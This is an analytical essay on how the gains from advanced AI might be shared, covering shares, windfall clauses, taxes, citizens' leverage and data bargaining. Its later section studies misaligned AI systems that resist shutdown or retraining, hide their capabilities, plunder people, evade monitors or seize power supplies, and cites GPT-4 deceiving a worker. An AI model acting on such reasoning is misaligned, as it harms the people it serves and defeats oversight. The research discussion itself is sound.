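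How much people gain from owning shares depends on how much they can afford to invest. Suppose someone puts $1,000 into a company worth $2 trillion, and its annual profit later reaches 2% of world output. Her share of the profit would be $1,200 a year if the company issued no further shares. The windfall clause would give her only $31, but it would give the same to someone who had nothing to invest. Governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own, but the price would already reflect the profits other investors expect.

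Owning shares may also bring little control. Bostrom would allow share classes with different voting rights, though he would like both votes and profits widely spread. At Anthropic, a single special share will give the seven founders 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, according to Kahawatungu. Buyers of ordinary shares will get a claim on future profits but very little say in what the AI does.

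### Paying other states to cooperate

Governments that host the leading developers could share benefits to secure other countries' cooperation. The United States might, for example, offer money, medical technology, military protection or access to its best models. In return, other states might adopt safety rules, keep dangerous systems from spreading or stop developing the most advanced AI themselves. O'Keefe has sketched such a coalition, in which sharing compensates members for the burden of regulation. Supporters of the approach point to the Marshall Plan, under which American aid to Western Europe after the Second World War also won the United States allies and markets.

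*Benefit-sharing* is different from *power-sharing*. Access to a medical AI makes a country healthier without threatening its supplier, whereas a vote on how to use the strongest models, or an unrestricted copy of one, changes the balance of power between the two countries. A small state might adopt safety rules in return for benefits alone, but China would probably want a share of power before it gave up its own programme. That again raises the question of how great powers would divide resources.

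The host state can make benefits safer to share by offering older models, limiting how fast they run or keeping them on its own computers. It can then cut off a country that breaks the agreement, which encourages members to comply, but it can also do this to a country that has done nothing wrong.

Suppose a state's own AI programme is worth 20 units to it, and a more advanced state promises it 30 units over ten years to close the programme. Once the programme is closed, the weaker state's fallback might be worth only 5. The stronger state could then reduce the payments to 6, and the weaker state would still be better off accepting. If the weaker state expects this, it will refuse the original deal even though both sides could gain from it.

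A country that agrees to stop its AI programme in return for payment could ask for most of the payment in advance, or for valuable assets held by a third party. It could also pause the programme but keep the chips and engineers, so that it could restart if it were cheated. That would make the agreement less useful for safety, because a country that can restart quickly has not given up much.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that benefit-sharing arrangements are likely to entrench dependence. They expect the United States and China to use sharing to win allies, much as they use foreign aid, while other countries gain little capacity of their own. In global health, they note, poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually haven't received the resulting products, such as those for fighting pandemics. Similarly, the United Nations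 declared that space exploration should benefit all humankind, but poorer countries remain far behind in using space technology.

The historical cases are brief, and AI access could be worth much more to poor countries than either precedent was. But the objection identifies a real conflict. Benefits that the host can withdraw are best for enforcing safety rules, but they also create dependence. Chips, trained engineers and local data centres would give a country lasting independence, but also the means to break the rules.

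Wiaterek and Snoeij want countries outside the two leading powers to look for their own bargaining power. Their main example is India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. India could demand access to the best models, and help building its own, in exchange for letting foreign companies sell there. This is ordinary bargaining from a better fallback position, and only countries whose market a developer would not want to lose can do it.

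### Promises made by late 2026

Very little of this is binding. The arrangements differ mostly in who could undo them:

| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on company profits | Binding law | The government that collects it |
| Anthropic's gift of 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund | Announced in its filing for the share sale | Depends on the terms of the gift |
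| OpenAI's cap on investors' returns | Abandoned in 2025 | OpenAI and its investors, who did so |
| Low or differential prices | At each company's discretion | The company, at any time |
| Windfall clause | Proposal, with no known signatory among the leading developers | – |
| Open global investment | Proposal, though anyone with access to the market can buy listed shares | – |
| International benefit-sharing | Mostly proposals | – |

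For years, OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was the best-known promise of this kind. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to its non-profit parent. This worked like a windfall clause with a threshold for each investor. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured and replaced the cap with ordinary shares, about a quarter of which went to the non-profit. The non-profit can now benefit long before anyone has made a hundredfold return, but if profits become enormous, most will go to other shareholders.

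Anthropic's fund also relies on shares. Kahawatungu reports that the company was valued at $965 billion in its last private funding round and might be worth more than $2 trillion when it lists, so a 5% stake would be worth roughly $50 billion to $100 billion. The company does not expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, so the fund would have to sell shares to spend anything soon.

We can compare the fund with the windfall clause by treating the fund's 5% stake as a claim on 5% of profits. The fund would then receive more than the clause would give away until profits reach about 1.3% of world output, or $1.5 trillion a year. The clause would give away more at higher profits, which are the case O'Keefe and colleagues designed it for. If profits were 2% of world output, the clause would give away about $251 billion a year, while the fund would receive $120 billion.

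How much the public gains also depends on who runs the fund, what it may spend the money on and whether anyone outside the company could sue if the plan changed. Investors can sue over false statements in a share offering, but most of the people a public benefit fund is supposed to help will not be investors.

Governments have promised less than companies have. The US and Chinese announcements of September and November 2026 dealt with dangerous incidents and military decisions, but not with who would receive the income from AI. A host government can already tax a developer's profits, but it has no duty to share any of that money with foreigners.

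## What can citizens bargain with once their labour is not needed?

At present, a government has to take its citizens into account. Taxes on their wages provide much of its revenue, they staff its offices and army, and they can halt the economy by refusing to work. After full automation, the government could fund itself from taxes on AI companies and have machines do the work. Citizens would then be worse off if bargaining failed, and could expect a smaller share unless they had some other way to put pressure on the state.

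### What citizens could still withhold

| Source of leverage | Why it works today | What remains after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Output stops when people stop working | Nothing, once machines can do every job |
| Votes | Politicians who ignore a majority lose office | The right to vote, though AI could help those in power shape what voters want |
| Taxes and law | Citizens elect the people who tax and regulate companies | The same powers, if whoever controls the police and courts still obeys the law |
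| Data | Developers train models on what people write and record | Little, if AI systems can produce or collect their own data |
| Land and permits | Data centres and power plants need sites and permission | Something for landowners and local voters, unless the national government overrules them |
| Unrest | Riots are costly, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd | Little, if AI can run the police and army |

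Strikes would probably lose their force well before the last job disappeared, because employers can respond by automating sooner. Land would keep its value for longer. Growiec and colleagues point out that its supply is fixed and that nobody can move it abroad to avoid a tax. But they also cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and most people own no land that a data centre developer would want.

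Citizens could keep the vote and still lose much of its value as a bargaining tool. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change what voters want. This elite has a reason to divide the public, and it does so faster as AI makes persuasion cheaper. Competition between two elites can instead push the public towards less division.

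*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could also let security services predict and prevent unrest. It describes a future in which people still vote, but the important decisions no longer depend on citizens or even on politicians.

### Why elites extended the vote

Nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a solution to a commitment problem. The elites feared a revolution, but a promise to share their wealth would not have been believable while they kept all the power.

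To illustrate their model, suppose 90% of people are poor and earn 10 units a year each, while each member of the elite earns 410, so the average is 50. The government can tax everyone at up to 50% and pay out the revenue equally. At higher rates, people would switch to work at home that it can't tax. At the top rate, a poor person ends up with 30 units and a member of the elite with 230. In a revolution, the poor would seize everything but destroy 55% of it, which would leave them with 25 units a year each and the elite with nothing.

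In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt. When they get the chance, the elite can offer them 30 units, but everyone knows the payments will stop once the danger has passed. If such a chance comes in one year out of ten, and people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, the offer is worth only a steady 13.8 units a year, so the poor would rather revolt and have 25. If they get the vote, they can set the tax and have 30 units every year, so the elite extends the vote and keeps its 230.

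If the poor could revolt in eight years out of ten, the elite would have to keep paying most of the time. Its offer would then be worth 26.4 units a year, and the elite could avoid extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state without real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

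The division is less clean than this suggests. If the chance comes in roughly 21% to 72% of years, the poor would accept one more payment if they expected to get the vote next time, but would revolt if the elite always put it off. (The authors later issued *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018).)

The British evidence fits the theory fairly well. Riots preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867, and the prime minister who introduced the first reform said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901. But the growing number of skilled workers also helped reduce inequality. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed to the spread of the vote, especially for women.

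### A promise made before the jobs disappear

Today's workers resemble the poor in a year when revolt is possible, because they have leverage now and may soon lose it. If someone promises them a basic income but they never get another chance to enforce it, the promise is worth only 12 units a year in the example, since they can count on 30 in the first year and 10 in every year after that. Judging by the model, they should ask for something that changes who makes later decisions.

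The elite in the model could offer the vote, but citizens of democracies already have it. They would need to secure something else, such as property, constitutional rights or a say over AI systems that enforce the law.

Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote away, because excluding people is hard once they have formed political parties. But France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup the following year. A government that didn't need its citizens' work or loyalty might find it even easier to take away their vote.

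The analogy is also weaker for strikes, which play no part in the model. Losing their wages would make the poor more willing to revolt. If their income fell from 10 units to zero and the elite gained what they lost, voting would give them only 25 units, no more than a revolution would. The poor would lose their leverage if the state could stop a revolt. If AI-run police reduced what they could expect from a revolution to 10 units, the elite in the original example would have no reason to offer them anything. In this model, when AI can run the police and army matters more than when it can do everyone's job.

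Several authors have made a similar argument about AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how people in rich countries would lose the leverage they have from being essential to creating wealth. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-powered government to a *rentier state*, which lives off oil or minerals and so has less reason to listen to its people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should tax the use of AI models before they lose any incentive to look after their citizens.

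That paper claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have spent a lot of oil money on jobs and subsidies for their citizens while giving them little political power. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it puts its oil revenue into a public fund. These cases suggest that citizens can receive an income without much power, and that strong institutions help if they exist before the money arrives. None of them shows what would happen in a country where nobody's work was needed, since even oil states need soldiers and officials.

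*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic. It predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and suggests that governments could focus redistribution on those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to keep the vote, but doubt that voting will still control what the government does. Nobody has tested whether it would under anything close to full automation.

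### Taxes and stakes compared

Citizens who still have leverage also need to know which policies to ask for. Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals over three stages of automation:

- People use AI as a tool.
- AI fully automates some essential tasks, while others still need people.
- AI automates every essential task.

In the first two stages, human work remains scarce and wages remain a stable share of income in the long run. Inequality rises for a while and then falls back towards its old level. In the last stage, almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots, so inequality depends on who owns that capital or receives the income from it.

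The long-run effects point the same way in all three stages:

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower | Fails if people can sell or accumulate stakes |
| Tax on capital, chips or robots, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Lower | Owners may hide capital or move it abroad |
| State permits to build chips or robots, with the revenue paid out equally | Unchanged | Lower | The state has to monitor what companies build |
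| Tax on energy or land, paid out equally | Unchanged | Probably somewhat lower | Natural resources earn a small share of income today |
| Tax on consumption, paid out equally | Unchanged | Probably somewhat lower | Misses whatever AI uses for purposes other than human consumption |
| Tax on AI services, such as a token tax, paid out equally | Unchanged | Unchanged | Software earns a shrinking share of income |

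A capital tax could greatly reduce income inequality after full automation. Suppose all income came from capital and was as concentrated as US share ownership is today, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.9. A 50% tax, paid out equally to everyone, would halve the coefficient to 0.45, close to the present US figure of 0.42 for income before redistribution. This assumes that owners can't avoid the tax.

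A token tax reduces inequality at first, perhaps by more than a capital tax would, because ownership of AI services is so concentrated. But this effect fades as income moves from software to hardware. Citizens who used their remaining leverage to win a permanent token tax could find that it raised very little, even if the government kept its promise.

Growiec and colleagues predict only the direction of these effects. They also assume that people remain in control of AI, since tax policy would not matter much otherwise.

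### Paying for the transition

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out how large the taxes would need to be while people still build AI. In their model, AI can replace some workers, while others are needed to build it. Replaceable workers compete directly with AI, so their wages fall as it gets cheaper. The builders' wages rise faster than output. (A third group, which includes nurses and managers, does neither, and its wages keep pace with output.)

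The next table applies their formulas to a simple case in which AI companies compete and there are as many replaceable workers as builders. Each worker and builder starts with a wage of 100. AI productivity is 1 when companies first find AI worth using.

| AI productivity | Replaceable worker's wage | Builder's wage | Tax on builders that keeps replaceable workers at 100 | Tax on builders that makes incomes equal |
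|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 49.5% |

When productivity reaches 4, a 25% tax on the builders restores the other workers' income to 100 and still leaves the builders with 150. As productivity rises further, the builders earn enough that a lower rate can keep the other workers at 100. But if everyone is to share equally in the growth, the rate has to keep rising.

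If one company has a monopoly on AI, the government could tax its profits instead. At first this would not raise enough, because wages start to fall immediately while profits are still tiny. In one of Jackson and Kanik's simulations, profits cover the loss only when productivity reaches about 5.9. Until then, the government would have to tax the builders as well to keep any group of workers from ending up worse off than before. A tax on the builders alone would be enough throughout the transition. The government could also cap the price of AI or tax away all the monopoly profit, which would bring back the competitive case.

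These results assume that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes them, and that the builders can't emigrate. They also don't extend to full automation, when there would be no human builders left to tax. Jackson and Kanik suggest that a similar tax could fall on the owners of other scarce inputs, such as computing equipment, energy and land. Those owners might be harder to tax than engineers are. (They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in 2025 that the answer would involve "taxes on people like me".)

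### What is hardest to take away

A yearly payment, a share that citizens can sell and a share that they can't sell might all provide the same income at first. But people could lose them in different ways:

| What citizens receive | Could the government cancel it? | Could they sell it too cheaply? | Could it shrink without anyone cancelling it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | Yes, in a single budget | No | Yes, if it grows more slowly than the economy |
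| Share they can sell | Only by overriding rights that other investors have too | Yes | Yes, if the company issues many new shares to others |
| Share they can't sell | Yes, by changing the special rules for such shares | No | Yes, for the same reason |

RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay by a group that campaigns for shared ownership, argues that a transfer "lasts only as long as it stays politically convenient". A government could also let the transfer lose value without cancelling it. If the economy grew by 10% a year and the payment stayed the same, the payment would lose about 85% of its value relative to average income in 20 years. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their profits.

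An ordinary share is better protected against the government, because rich investors would defend the same property rights. But a citizen who needs money can sell it and lose her claim for good. RadicalxChange therefore opposes giving people shares they can sell. It cites Russia's vouchers as a warning, although most Russians seem not to have sold theirs for cash.

A ban on sales prevents this, but it creates a separate class of property that mostly belongs to people with little power. A later government could reduce those citizens' rights without affecting anyone else's. The danger may be greater if a public fund holds all the shares, because whoever controls the fund controls everyone's stake. Some participants in the discussion behind RadicalxChange's essay worried that such funds become less trustworthy as they grow. Others feared that people paid to own AI might stop objecting to how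 companies used it.

On this test, the best option is probably to give each citizen a share in her own name, with the same legal rights as an investor's share except that she can't sell it. The government would then find it harder to take from citizens without also taking from investors. Even this protection depends on courts that can enforce property rights against whoever controls the most powerful AI.

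Some proposals would transfer ownership on a large scale. US Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would move half the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers into a public fund that would pay every American a dividend. OpenAI has also called for a public wealth fund, with AI companies providing the initial money.

RadicalxChange discusses another arrangement, in which a developer names a price for its most capable model, pays a yearly fee based on that price and has to sell the model to anyone who offers that price. With a 2% fee, a developer that named $500 billion would pay $10 billion a year. It could save $8 billion a year by naming $100 billion, but would risk having to sell the model for that amount. The government could be the only permitted buyer, as it was when Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977. That would deter a developer from naming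 a low price only if the government had the money and was willing to buy. If private buyers are allowed, the highest bidder may be the company that would make the most money from the model, which isn't necessarily the one the public would want to run it.

### Data as leverage today

Writers, artists and programmers have some leverage over AI developers now, because developers want their work as training data. In the summer of 2021, when Anthropic was a few months old, a memo about paying such people circulated among its leaders. It became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors. Amodei and two colleagues commented in the margins, but RadicalxChange's essay says that the author is unknown. (The group's earlier announcement, *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026), attributed the memo to Amodei.)

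The memo argued that large companies were using many people's labour to train models that would make that labour obsolete. It predicted that the companies would become unpopular but keep taking data, that creators would try to restrict access to their work and that governments would crack down. To avoid this, it proposed giving people equity in each model in proportion to the data they had contributed, voluntarily at first and later as a legal right. Creators would get a lasting claim in exchange for leverage they were likely to lose, much as the poor got the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

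Amodei thought the market might reach a similar arrangement eventually, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony". According to RadicalxChange, no AI company has adopted or publicly proposed the idea. A company that paid for data would have to compete with others that used the same material for free.

Creators could put pressure on every developer at once if they bargained together. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) supports this, and suggests technical tools for estimating what each person's data is worth. But US antitrust law forbids such bargaining, or at least makes people afraid to try it. RadicalxChange wants an exemption like the one American farm cooperatives received in 1922, and reports that the Trump administration has urged Congress to allow something similar.

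Without such an exemption, individual creators have done badly. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 public data deals. Most of the value went to aggregators, which collect other people's data, and the documented royalties for creators rounded to zero.

Going to court has brought in more money but no stake. In June 2025 the judge in the *Bartz* case ruled that training a model on books was fair use, so it didn't require the writers' permission. Anthropic was still liable for keeping a library of pirated copies. According to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), the court approved a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026, apparently the largest ever for copyright infringement by an AI company. The settlement is about 0.16% of Anthropic's last private valuation.

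*Just Take the Cash*, an article on the settlement, puts the payment at roughly $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 works. Anthropic must destroy the pirated copies but can train on lawfully obtained copies of the same books. The settlement gives authors no share of future income and doesn't bind any other company.

About 125 copyright cases against AI developers are still active, and most concern how the developers obtained the material. ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld's *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus defends its use of training data as fair use but warns investors about copyright liability. The threat of further lawsuits therefore still gives copyright holders some bargaining power. They would have much less if developers bought one lawful copy of everything they needed, or if models could learn mostly from other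 AI systems' output.

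## When would an AI system bargain rather than take?

In the bargains discussed so far, people own the AI and argue with each other about what it produces. An AI system with goals of its own might want a share too, and people would then have to deal with it as another party.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes the kind of AI that would be in this position. Its goals conflict at least partly with people's. It reasons strategically, predicting what others will do and planning around those predictions. It is also moderately powerful, so people can't reliably control it, but it can't be sure of defeating them. It doesn't have to be conscious, so the argument doesn't depend on whether digital minds matter morally.

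Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats an AI's preferences simply as a summary of what it reliably does. If AI remains a tool without goals, the second party in the model is whoever controls the AI.

The assumption of strategic reasoning has some support. Salib and Goldstein mention a safety test in which GPT-4 needed a hired worker to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots, and claimed to be blind. They also cite CICERO, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy better than the average person, partly by making alliances and then breaking them. But the models below make the much stronger assumption that an AI has stable goals and weighs the long-run consequences of every move. The AI systems in the GT-HARMBENCH tests were less consistent, since their choices changed when the same payoffs came with a story.

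### Buying zinc or stealing it

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that is far more capable than any person, wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and gives no weight to human welfare. The AI needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. If it steals the zinc, people can do nothing, or they can pay to recover it and punish the AI.

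| What happens | The AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys | E | Their best outcome |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | S | −H |
| The AI steals and people punish it | −P | −C |

The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, and worst if people punish it, so S > E > −P. We can solve the model by starting from the last decision. People punish a theft only if this costs them less than accepting it. The AI therefore buys if

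C < H and E > −P.

If people would lose 50 from a theft and 20 from punishing it, the AI buys, but if they would lose 80 from punishing it, the AI steals, however severe the punishment would be.

Thompson's examples of punishments include fines, limits on electricity and computing, and the loss of internet access or a deposit. These could work on an AI whose hardware the police can reach. They would work less well on an AI with hidden copies abroad. People might also ignore small thefts because punishing them would cost too much.

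A superintelligence might be able to evade any punishment. Suppose one such AI dominates the world and nobody can escape it. If it takes everything this year, it gets S, but people then produce much less, so it gets only s in each later year. If it takes a moderate amount as a tax, it gets T every year. Let β be the value it places today on a unit it will receive next year. It prefers the tax if

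T/(1 − β) ≥ S + βs/(1 − β),

which simplifies to

β ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, β has to be at least 0.67 for the tax to be worth as much to the AI as plunder. An AI with a β of 0.9 would value the tax at 400 and plunder at 190.

The same condition applies if several equally strong AIs each control a territory and people can move production between territories. In that case, an AI that takes everything loses its producers to a rival. Being able to move protects people only if some rival would take less and the AIs don't collude.

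In both cases the AI pays nothing for what it takes, but it does pay in Thompson's last case, where it has only one chance to take anything. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves little to steal, and demand payment before they produce more. The AI pays if βE is at least what it could earn by ignoring them.

Thompson concludes that total plunder can happen only when people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it next month would have little reason to wait, and Salib and Goldstein expect developers to replace any AI whose goals differ from the developers'.

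Avoiding total plunder is also a low standard. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, and argues that a patient owner would give them food, health care and education if doing so let it extract more from them.

### How the human share shrinks

Mohseni uses a higher standard, which is whether people end up better off than they were before AI. The main symbols are:

- x is the share of all resources that people get. The AI gets the rest.
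- κ is the AI's capability, meaning how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources.
- θ is its independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help. It runs from 0 to 1.
- p is its bargaining power, such as greater patience or speed, also from 0 to 1.
- δ is the fraction of their earlier welfare that people lose if talks fail.
- α is its alignment, the weight it gives to human welfare compared with its own goal.

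Suppose α is 0, so the AI doesn't care about people at all. On its own it achieves κθ, and with a deal it achieves κ(1 − x). It gains from the deal only if

x < 1 − θ.

A highly capable AI that still needs people can have as much reason to share as a less capable one, because capability cancels out of the comparison between sharing and taking. In Mohseni's main example, AI makes resources in human hands three times as productive, so people need only a third of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI that doesn't care about people can gain from giving them that third only if θ is below two-thirds.

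How much people actually get depends on p. Mohseni uses a version of the Nash solution that maximises

(people's gain)^(1 − p) × (the AI's gain)^p.

The next table applies this to an uncaring AI when failed talks would cost people half their earlier welfare. Welfare before AI is 100.

| AI's bargaining power (p) | Human share, θ = 0.2 | Human welfare, θ = 0.2 | Human share, θ = 0.6 | Human welfare, θ = 0.6 |
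|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 61% | 133 | 35% | 102 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 109 | 25% | 84 |
| 0.85 | 22% | 76 | 17% | 62 |
| Close to 1 | 13% | 50 | 13% | 50 |

Even when the AI can do only a fifth of its work alone, people end up worse off than before once p passes about 0.62. They accept the bargain because refusing would leave them worse off still. The AI could bring this about without starting a war, by outbidding people for land and energy.

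Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that would benefit both sides was possible with an uncaring AI in 62% of them, but people actually ended up better off in only 37%. The difference came from the AI's bargaining power. (These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.)

Competition among AI systems can raise the human share. Suppose several AIs want to work with people, who can choose only one of them. The winner achieves κ(1 − x) and each loser achieves κθ, so the AIs raise x, the share they offer people, until it reaches 1 − θ. If θ is 0.6, people get 40% instead of the 17% they would get from a single AI with a p of 0.85, which is enough to make them better off than before. If θ is 0.9, even competition gets them only 10%. Copies of one model, or AIs that one developer runs, might bargain as a single party instead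 of competing.

People can also compete with each other. If an AI can buy the same input from any of several human groups, they undercut each other until the group that sells gets no more than its fallback, much as two host states could lose everything by competing for one developer. A group that alone controls something the AI needs, such as chip production, does much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite with such control stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody.

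Over time, competition could also favour AIs that leave people less. Suppose AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, and aligned ones leave a third of theirs to people. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and confiscate half the resources of each one caught, misaligned AIs keep three quarters of their resources on average. Aligned AIs keep only two thirds, so misaligned AIs multiply faster.

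Once θ reaches 1, the AI gains nothing from human help. It then leaves people better off than before only if it cares about them or they can do it enough damage. If they can't threaten damage, people gain in Mohseni's example only if α is at least 0.35 when κ is 1, 0.84 when κ is 10 and 0.98 when κ is 100. These thresholds depend on how we scale the two sides' welfare. They rise towards 1 as κ grows because the AI's preferences are linear, so a more capable AI gives up more of its goal for each unit it leaves to people. An AI with satiable preferences would not need to be nearly perfectly aligned to leave people better off.

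People might try to stop AI development before θ gets that high. An AI that still needed them could promise to keep sharing, but its promise would have the same commitment problem as the elite's promises to the poor. Both sides can lose if people stop a transition that would have benefited everyone under a binding deal. If people stop any AI they know is highly capable, even an aligned one may have a reason to hide what it can do.

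### Contracts and property for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could give AI systems a reason to cooperate. Their starting point is a Prisoner's Dilemma with illustrative payoffs:

| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacks by people include shutting the AI down or retraining it. Under current law an AI is its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to replace one that pursues goals the developer doesn't share. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each get 1,000.

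A contract not to attack would not work, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. A right for AI systems not to be shut down would have a similar problem, since people couldn't credibly promise to respect it for good. But a court can enforce small trades, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own what they earn and sue people who damage them, as companies can. They see no need to give AI systems political rights such as the vote.

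In one example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so the law could deter it from fraud or violence, whereas threatening to punish an AI achieves little if it already expects its owner to delete it.

The calculation treats later trades as worth as much as the first. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but if the discounting is steep enough, no number of trades would be enough. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − β), where β is now the discount factor from one trade to the next, and this exceeds 5,000 only if β is above 0.9994. That allows the parties to discount the future by up to about 20% a year if they trade every day, but only about 0.7% a year if they trade once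 a month.

Trade doesn't remove the danger of mutual fear either. A party that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, staying peaceful is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%.

A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the forum post introducing the article, asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein accept that trading existing resources can keep the peace only until the AI has bought what it wants. After that, people must have work to sell.

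People might still have something to offer an AI even if it could do every job better. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she is better off paying an accountant $300. An AI might similarly pay people to maintain its servers if it had more valuable uses for its chips.

Whether an AI would bargain or take depends on what it is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips can save some by hiring people. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

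The historical evidence that trade promotes peace is encouraging, but it comes from relations between people, who could not copy themselves or replace all their trading partners with machines. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. In a later experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

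Developers might also oppose the proposal. AXRP's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses whether companies could profit from making AIs with rights. A developer could not simply keep whatever such an AI earned, so it would have less reason to build one.

### Does the AI keep needing people?

Thompson is more hopeful than Mohseni mainly because Thompson assumes that people keep producing something the AI can't easily replace. In the earlier example, the AI collected 40 a year in tax, or 100 once and 10 a year afterwards. If it had better robots, it could take the mines and run them itself, so s would rise:

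| What the AI gets each year after taking everything (s) | Patience needed for it to prefer the tax (β) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | No amount is enough |

Thompson assumes that s stays below T, reasoning that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. Mohseni assumes that θ rises with capability, reasoning that AI will eventually do all human work and robots will build its chips. Neither derives the assumption from a model.

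The two also disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they judge outcomes by different standards. A patient AI that taxed people heavily but left them enough to keep working would avoid what Thompson calls a catastrophe. Mohseni would count the same outcome as a failure if people had been better off before AI.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal applies to the period when AI still gains from trade and could still lose from a war. They think this period could be long, while Mohseni expects the gains from trade to disappear as θ approaches 1. A legal right would then protect people only if someone could still enforce it against the AI, or if the AI cared enough to respect it.

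An AI that no longer needed people might still leave them alone if it could get everything it wanted elsewhere. Mohseni accepts this but points out that an AI with insatiable goals would also want the resources people have. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring both how capable AI is and how much of its labour, chips and power supply still depends on people.

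## What if a party threatens to make things worse?

Nash's model of bargaining leaves out blackmail. Where blackmail is possible, a party with little to offer may get a better deal by threatening to do harm.

### Threats and offers

Victoria, the vegetarian, gave money to fight poverty so that Paul would stop eating meat, which he ate because it was convenient. In a nastier exchange that Forethought describes, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She therefore commits to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources, though she has no other reason to mistreat them.

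Paul was making Victoria an offer, because if she had turned him down, she would have been no worse off than if they had never met. Alice is making a threat, because whatever Bob decides, he ends up worse off than if she had never existed.

Suppose Alice demands 30 units. Carrying out the threat would cost her 1 unit, and Bob would consider it as bad as losing 50.

| What happens | Bob's gain or loss | Alice's gain or loss |
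|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Bob pays | −30 | +30 |
| Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat | −50 | −1 |

If Bob gives Alice the 30 units, no animal suffers, but he has less for everything else he values, and Alice may use them for things he considers worthless. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

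The more Bob cares about the mistreatment, the more Alice can demand. If he thought it was as bad as losing 10 units, she could get at most 10, but if he thought it was as bad as losing 500, she could take everything he owned. Caring strongly about something that others would give up for little in return helps in moral trade, but a threatener can target the same preference.

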